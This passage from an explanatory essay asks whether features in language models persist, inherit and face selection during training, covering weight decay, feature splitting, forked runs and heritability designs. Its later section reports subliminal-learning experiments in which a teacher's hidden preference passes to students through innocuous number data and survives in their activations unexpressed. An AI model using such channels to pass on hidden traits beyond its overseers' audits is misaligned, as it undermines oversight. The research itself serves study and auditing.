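and the best strength is s = c/(c + λ). With λ at 0.1, a feature with a usefulness of 1 settles at 0.91, one with 0.1 settles at 0.50, and one with 0.01 settles at 0.09. Features that stop being useful shrink. Without weight decay, a useless feature could last indefinitely because nothing pushes it away, so persistence alone doesn't prove that a feature is useful.

This reason has good support in the small arithmetic networks, where changing the weight decay changed how many frequencies survived, and the equations explain why. The evidence is less direct for language models. Bernas and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss was to each component of the activations. The components that preserved a model's predictions made up about 7 percent of those available but accounted for 49 percent of the total squared sensitivity. That share rose to 75 percent when the researchers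 averaged each component's sensitivity over examples before squaring it.

The averaging matters because gradient descent adds up the effects of many examples. If strengthening a component helps on half of them and does equal harm on the other half, the loss is sensitive to that component on every example, but the gradients cancel. The 75 percent figure suggests that training acts mainly on a small set of useful components. But Bernas and colleagues did not follow individual components between checkpoints, so they can't tell whether those components last longer. A direct test would measure each feature's effect on the loss over a broad sample of text at step 10,000, then check how well that effect predicts survival after accounting for the matching baseline.

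### Lasting because other features depend on it

A feature might also resist change because later parts of the network have come to rely on it. Suppose n components read a feature's direction, and turning it by a small angle θ adds ½aθ² to the loss for each of them. If the turn also reduces the loss elsewhere by Fθ, the direction settles at an angle of F/(na). When F/a is 0.2 radians, a feature read by one component turns by about 11 degrees, and a feature read by ten turns by about 1 degree. The components could adapt if they all turned with the feature, but until they did, the network would keep an arrangement that might no longer be the best available.

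A useful feature lasts because the model would do worse with nothing in its place, but an entrenched feature can last even when a better replacement exists, because switching would temporarily raise the loss.

The hierarchy records which features fire together, not which depend on each other, so the many features below the carriers may not depend on them. The survival data also don't support a simple version of the idea. If each additional dependent made a feature safer, roots should outlast mids. Both outlasted leaves by a wide margin, but the study found no significant difference between roots and mids in either model (p = 0.92 and p = 0.47). And the carriers' directions, which other components would have to read to depend on them, kept changing after the carriers' firing patterns had settled.

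Induction heads are a clearer case of dependence because they use the output of previous-token heads, but nobody has shown that previous-token heads last longer as a result. Researchers could test this kind of effect by copying a checkpoint, cutting the connections from one feature to the components that read it in one copy, and continuing to train both copies. If dependence protects features, the disconnected feature should drift further than an equally useful one whose connections were left intact.

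### Lasting because it influences its own training

A feature could, in principle, affect training in a way that preserves the feature. Every feature in the earlier growth equations does this in a weak sense, because its strength scales its own gradient. In the model of memorising and generalising circuits, this gives a stronger circuit a head start, because it grows faster while the error it corrects outweighs weight decay. It does not protect the circuit once weight decay outweighs that error, because greater strength then speeds up its decline.

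In a stronger sense, a feature would sustain itself by changing the model's outputs, which would then change later training data or feedback in a way that keeps the feature in place. This cannot happen in Pythia's pretraining because its developers fixed the text and its order in advance, so the model's predictions at step 10,000 cannot change the text it trains on at step 20,000. Such a loop can occur only when a model's outputs affect its later training, as they do when it learns by trial and error.

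No study that tracks features has found one that lasts because it influences the model's training data, and none was designed to look for one. Researchers could test for this with two copies of a model that learns from its own outputs. In one copy, they would suppress the feature whenever the model generates training data, but leave it active during weight updates. If the feature faded faster in that copy, and suppressing a comparable feature did not have the same effect, its influence on the data would have been helping it last.

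## Whether features inherit anything

Inheritance requires a parent and a separate offspring, but a training run contains only one network. Each step alters the network's weights slightly, so a feature at step 20,000 resembles one at step 10,000 mainly because most of what produced it is still in place. Nearly all the resemblance that researchers have found between features at successive checkpoints is of this kind. It is like the resemblance between a child's height at ten and the same child's height at eleven. A lineage in this sense mostly records how one thing changes over time.

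A feature whose direction changes sharply near step 1,000 has not reproduced, just as a caterpillar has not reproduced when it becomes a butterfly. If features that are broad at step 10,000 are still broad at step 20,000, the correlation measures stability. Inheritance requires a new feature that gets its particular form from an existing one. Gradient descent has no operation that copies one feature's weights into another's, but it might have that effect indirectly, so the possible cases are worth checking.

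### Features that split

Enlarging the dictionary can split a feature even when the network stays the same. Barez and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "bank" being replaced by one for river banks and one for investment banks. They also describe a related fault called absorption. A feature for words that start with S can fail to fire on "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. Between two checkpoints, this would look like a parent feature losing tokens to a new one, even if the network represented the first letter of "short" exactly as before. A linear probe for words that start with S would expose the error, because it would still respond to "short".

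Training a small and a large dictionary at both checkpoints would help show whether the network itself had changed. If the large dictionary already separates the two kinds of bank at step 10,000, the distinction is older than the apparent split. If no dictionary or probe can separate them at step 10,000 but several can at step 20,000, the network probably learned the distinction in between.

Even then, training might have built both narrow features directly from the text, without using the "bank" feature. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the checkpoint from step 10,000 onward, subtracting the "bank" direction from the activations in the first and the direction of an unrelated feature of similar strength in the second. If the narrow features formed in the second copy but not the first, the "bank" feature was a cause of them. The network might rebuild the feature in another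 direction, so the researchers would have to keep updating the direction they subtract. In Ding and colleagues' arithmetic networks, some frequencies formed even after the researchers had removed them from the starting embedding, so a feature doesn't always need an earlier version of itself.

Something can also help cause a feature to form without being its parent. Barez and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment in which Catherine Olsson and colleagues built a previous-token head's function into the network's architecture. One-layer models then acquired an in-context learning ability that they otherwise never develop, and deeper models acquired it earlier. This is good evidence that previous-token heads help induction heads form. But the two heads do different jobs, so an induction head depends on the previous-token head without being a new head of the same kind.

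A stronger test would give the suspected parent feature an arbitrary association and check whether later features share it. Researchers could train two copies of the model and, in one of them, add the "bank" direction to the activations whenever the text contains "violin", stopping once the narrow features begin to form. If the river feature then fires on "violin" in that copy but not in the other, it has inherited an association from the "bank" feature that it would not have learned from the text.

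### Heads that multiply

When Wang and Murfet gave extra weight to the tokens that an induction circuit predicts, their models often developed three induction heads instead of one. The extra heads could be copies of the first, but they could just as well have formed in parallel. Heads start out interchangeable, and Barez and colleagues report that in controlled settings many of them gradually develop induction-like behavior, with largely additive effects.

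An existing head may even make a duplicate less likely. According to Tian, a learned feature removes most of the error that would cause a similar one to develop. Researchers could test this by disabling the first induction head as soon as it forms. The others should then form later or not at all if they are copied from it, and sooner if it was suppressing them. Researchers could also compare the heads' quirks, such as the kinds of token on which they fail. Copies should share more of these with each other than with induction heads from other training runs.

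### "Descendants" that only overlap

*Features have life history. And we should care* uses the most explicit language of descent, calling Pythia-160M's 51 persistent carriers "seeds" and the 1,484 features below them in the hierarchy "descendants". The hierarchy records only overlaps in firing, so a feature's origin doesn't affect whether it counts as a descendant.

One published example traces the layer-8 carrier for sentence openers such as "Although". Of the 15 direct descendants listed, four are in layer 2 and four in layer 5. The network computes both layers before layer 8, so the carrier can't supply their input. The example also conflicts with the study's method section, which allows links only from an earlier layer to a later one. Gradients travel backwards through the layers during training, so the carrier could have influenced the features in those layers, but an overlap in firing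 isn't evidence that it did.

The descendants also don't look much like their supposed parents. The strongest tokens for one of the layer-2 features include a slash, "younger" and "videos". Across the 916 links in the hierarchy, the eight strongest tokens of each pair of linked features overlapped by an average of 5.6 percent, or less than half a token. The life-history study reasonably uses this figure to argue that the links are not a product of absorption, but the figure also weakens the case for inheritance.

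The directions of linked features are somewhat better evidence for inheritance. In Pythia-410M, linked pairs had a median absolute cosine similarity of about 0.43, 4.3 times that of unlinked pairs from the same layers. However, the residual stream is a simpler explanation than descent, because a direction active on a token in layer 4 can still be present in layer 11, where a second dictionary will find it again.

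The order of events is also uncertain. Much of the hierarchy was already in place at step 1,000, the first checkpoint after the start, so we can't tell from the data which of its early features formed first. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational. A causal test would suppress one carrier in one copy of the model from step 1,000 onwards and an equally broad feature in another copy, then count how many new features form among the carrier's tokens in each.

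### Training runs that branch

Lineages do branch when someone copies a whole network. In what Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment, researchers continue training two or more copies of one checkpoint and change a single factor between them, such as the order of the remaining data. Barez and colleagues say a standard way of comparing the results comes from a 2020 study by Jonathan Frankle and colleagues, who restarted training from different checkpoints with different random noise.

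The comparison uses the straight path between the two final sets of weights. Suppose both networks have a loss of 2.8. Averaging each pair of weights gives the network halfway between them. If its loss is also about 2.8, no barrier separates the two networks. If its loss is 6, they have settled into different solutions. Frankle and colleagues found that networks forked early in training could end in different solutions, while those forked later tended to have no barrier between them. Barez and colleagues caution that two networks with no barrier between them may still work differently.

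A forked training run has a clear parent, at least two offspring, and a known cause of their resemblance. A researcher has to copy the network, but this doesn't rule out inheritance, since a virus also relies on a cell to copy it. The whole network is copied at once, so its features are copied together, like the genes of a dividing bacterium. The same is true of models fine-tuned from a common base. Comparing their features takes care, because fine-tuned dictionaries can give the same entry different meanings in different branches.

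This limits how precisely selection among networks could act on features. Suppose a company fine-tunes ten copies of a model and keeps the one that writes the best code. Every feature in that copy survives, including some that have nothing to do with code. A feature could therefore spread through many generations of models mostly because other features in those models got them selected.

### Traits that pass through training data

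A trait can also pass between models when nobody copies the weights that carry it. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data that seem unrelated to it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, follow much the same procedure:

1. Instruct the teacher to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
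2. Discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune the student on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often answers "cat" much more than before. Cloud and colleagues explained this with a proof for a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Let Δ be the teacher's small change in weights, and let J hold the rates at which the network's outputs on the training inputs change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this move and the teacher's is

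Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖²

which can't be negative. For example, take two weights, a teacher's change of (0.1, 0.2), and one output with rates (3, −1). The output changes by 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. With η at 1, the student moves by 0.1 × (3, −1) = (0.3, −0.1), and the overlap is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. The argument works for any training input, including random numbers. If the student had started from other weights, its rates would differ from the teacher's and the overlap could be negative.

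The proof suggests that a common starting point may be necessary, and early experiments with unrelated models mostly failed. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with Pythia-160M models and with OLMo models of a billion parameters. They gave teachers a preference for an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and counted how many student runs ended with a stronger preference than every control run:

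| What teacher and student share | Pythia: runs above all controls | Pythia: median gain in those runs | OLMo: runs above all controls | OLMo: median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same finished base model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Data order (Pythia) or text collection (OLMo) only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
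| None of these | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Transfer was by far the strongest between copies of one finished model. Sharing only the random starting weights helped in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Some transfer occurred even between models that shared neither, so common descent strengthens transfer but isn't necessary for it.

When Tang and colleagues trained other students on richer data, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, students that shared the teacher's base model no longer had a consistent advantage. The preference passed on under all four conditions. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) found the same in Pythia-410M, where students from a separately trained base acquired at least as much of the trait. It attributes this to similarities in the unembedding that arise when models train on similar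 data.

A closely related checkpoint can also be poor at acquiring a preference. In Pythia-160M, numbers from the checkpoint at step 85,000 produced a stronger preference in later checkpoints than in the step-85,000 checkpoint itself. The abilities to transmit and to acquire a preference evidently develop separately during training.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned their students with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The effect depended on the size of the addition and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction before a conversation. In one case, a student named wolves in 50.4 percent of its answers under the prompt used in training but only 12.9 percent under an empty one, close to the 8.9 percent it started with. Tang and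 colleagues found transfer when they trained all the weights of Pythia-160M, so LoRA can't be essential in every model.

### How faithfully a trait passes on

Where subliminal learning does occur, the teacher causes the student to resemble it, as Godfrey-Smith's definition of reproduction requires of a parent. The resemblance is loose. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how a teacher's preference changed a student's liking for 30 alternatives of the same type, such as colors or cities. In 75.3 percent of 900 cases, some other preference grew more than the teacher's own. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. But related preferences gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 test conditions. The students therefore resembled their own teachers more than chance would explain, which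 is enough to meet Godfrey-Smith's definition.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) followed a preference for owls through ten generations of models. Each student started as a fresh copy of the same base model and was trained only on number sequences written by the previous generation. The original teachers mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6 percent of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1 percent. The base model mentioned owls in none of its 300 answers.

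Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had moved from the base model's along the direction in which the teachers had moved. At one late layer, the tenth generation still showed 57.5 percent of the teachers' shift. With an empty system prompt, these students never mentioned owls, but their activations were still shifted. When the researchers added the students' shift to the activations of the untreated base model, it mentioned owls in 18.9 percent of its answers under the same empty prompt. A model can therefore carry the trait without expressing it.

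This is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing that a feature is inherited. It is still a change in a whole model's activations, and a positive reading doesn't prove that the change represents owls, because a decoy direction built only from dolphin prompts also gave positive readings.

The teachers also differed in reproductive success. Eight teachers trained by the same recipe all mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of their number sequences that passed the filter ranged from 1.5 to 96.5 percent. One teacher wrote mostly text when asked for numbers, so its student had little to learn from, and the trait died out. The researchers chose two of the three successful lineages for their high pass rates, so the slow decline may not be typical. For natural selection to occur, students would have to inherit their teacher's pass rate as well as its liking for owls.

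### Resemblance without descent

Features can resemble each other closely without a common ancestor because they solve the same problem, much as bats and birds both have wings because both had to solve the problem of flight. In 2025, Oskar van der Wal and colleagues released the PolyPythias, additional Pythia training runs with different seeds. According to Barez and colleagues, abilities emerge at similar stages across these runs and representations develop in much the same way, though a few runs differ substantially.

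Similar training text makes it hard to tell whether features inherit anything. If two networks both have a feature for apostrophes, the most likely explanation is that both were trained on text with many apostrophes. Barez and colleagues describe a study that tracked predictions for a million tokens across five pretraining runs. The models learned frequent tokens, and tokens in short, common contexts, earlier and with less variation between runs.

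Tang and colleagues found that the released PolyPythias models meant to differ only in their starting weights all started from the same weights, so they trained two replacements for their own experiments. Researchers who relied on the released models for comparisons may have attributed similarities to the data that came from the shared starting weights. The problem doesn't affect the runs in which both the starting weights and the data order vary.

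### Measuring heritability

Resemblance between parent and offspring is therefore evidence of inheritance only when it exceeds the resemblance between unrelated runs. Biologists measure this with a parent-offspring regression. They plot each offspring's trait against its parent's and fit a straight line. When each offspring has a single parent, heritability is the slope:

b = Cov(parent, offspring) / Var(parent)

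A slope of 1 means that offspring keep all of their parent's difference from the average, and a slope of 0 means that they keep none. The slope can be estimated only if the parents differ, so it can't be estimated from the owl experiment, where all the original teachers scored 100 percent.

It would be a mistake to put many kinds of feature into one regression. Full stops are common in English and court citations are rare, so a full-stop feature will be broader than a citation feature in any run. The slope would be high even between networks with no common ancestor. The regression should compare different networks' versions of one feature, as in this design:

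1. Train five networks from different seeds to step 10,000 and find the apostrophe feature in each.
2. Measure its breadth.
3. Fork each network into two copies. Give the copies different data from then on, and use the same two data streams for every parent.
4. At step 20,000, train new dictionaries with fresh seeds, find the apostrophe feature in each copy, and measure its breadth again.

Invented results might look like this:

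| Parent | Parent's breadth (%) | Breadth in the two copies (%) | Average of the copies (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2.8 and 3.2 | 3.0 |
| B | 3 | 3.2 and 3.6 | 3.4 |
| C | 4 | 4.4 and 4.0 | 4.2 |
| D | 5 | 4.2 and 4.6 | 4.4 |
| E | 6 | 4.9 and 5.1 | 5.0 |

The parents and their offspring both average 4. Multiplying each parent's difference from the average by its offspring's difference gives 2.0, 0.6, 0, 0.4 and 2.0, which add up to 5. The parents' squared differences add up to 10, so the slope is 5/10, or 0.5. A parent one point broader than average has offspring half a point broader than average. There are 120 ways to assign the five offspring averages to the five parents, and the true assignment gives the highest slope. If descent made no difference, that would happen about once in 120 experiments.

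Measurement error would lower the estimated slope. If 20 percent of the measured variation among parents came from the dictionaries and not from the networks, the true slope would be 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. Training two dictionaries on each parent checkpoint would show how large this correction should be. Starting the offspring's dictionaries from the parent's would raise the estimate, because parent and offspring would then share some errors.

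The slope would also depend on when the runs fork and how long they continue. If Frankle and colleagues' result extends to features, early forks should give a lower slope than late ones. Because a forked network begins as an exact copy, a high slope would show only that features persist when the whole network is copied with them.

Researchers could extend the "violin" test to find out whether new features inherit anything from older ones. They would make five copies of one checkpoint and have the "bank" feature fire on "violin" with a strength of 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, using a different strength in each copy. After training all five copies further on identical data, they would measure how strongly the new river feature in each copy fires on "violin". Strengths of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 would give a slope of 0.3, meaning that the new feature had inherited about a third of the "bank" feature's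 response to the word. If new features formed directly from the text, the slope would be close to zero.
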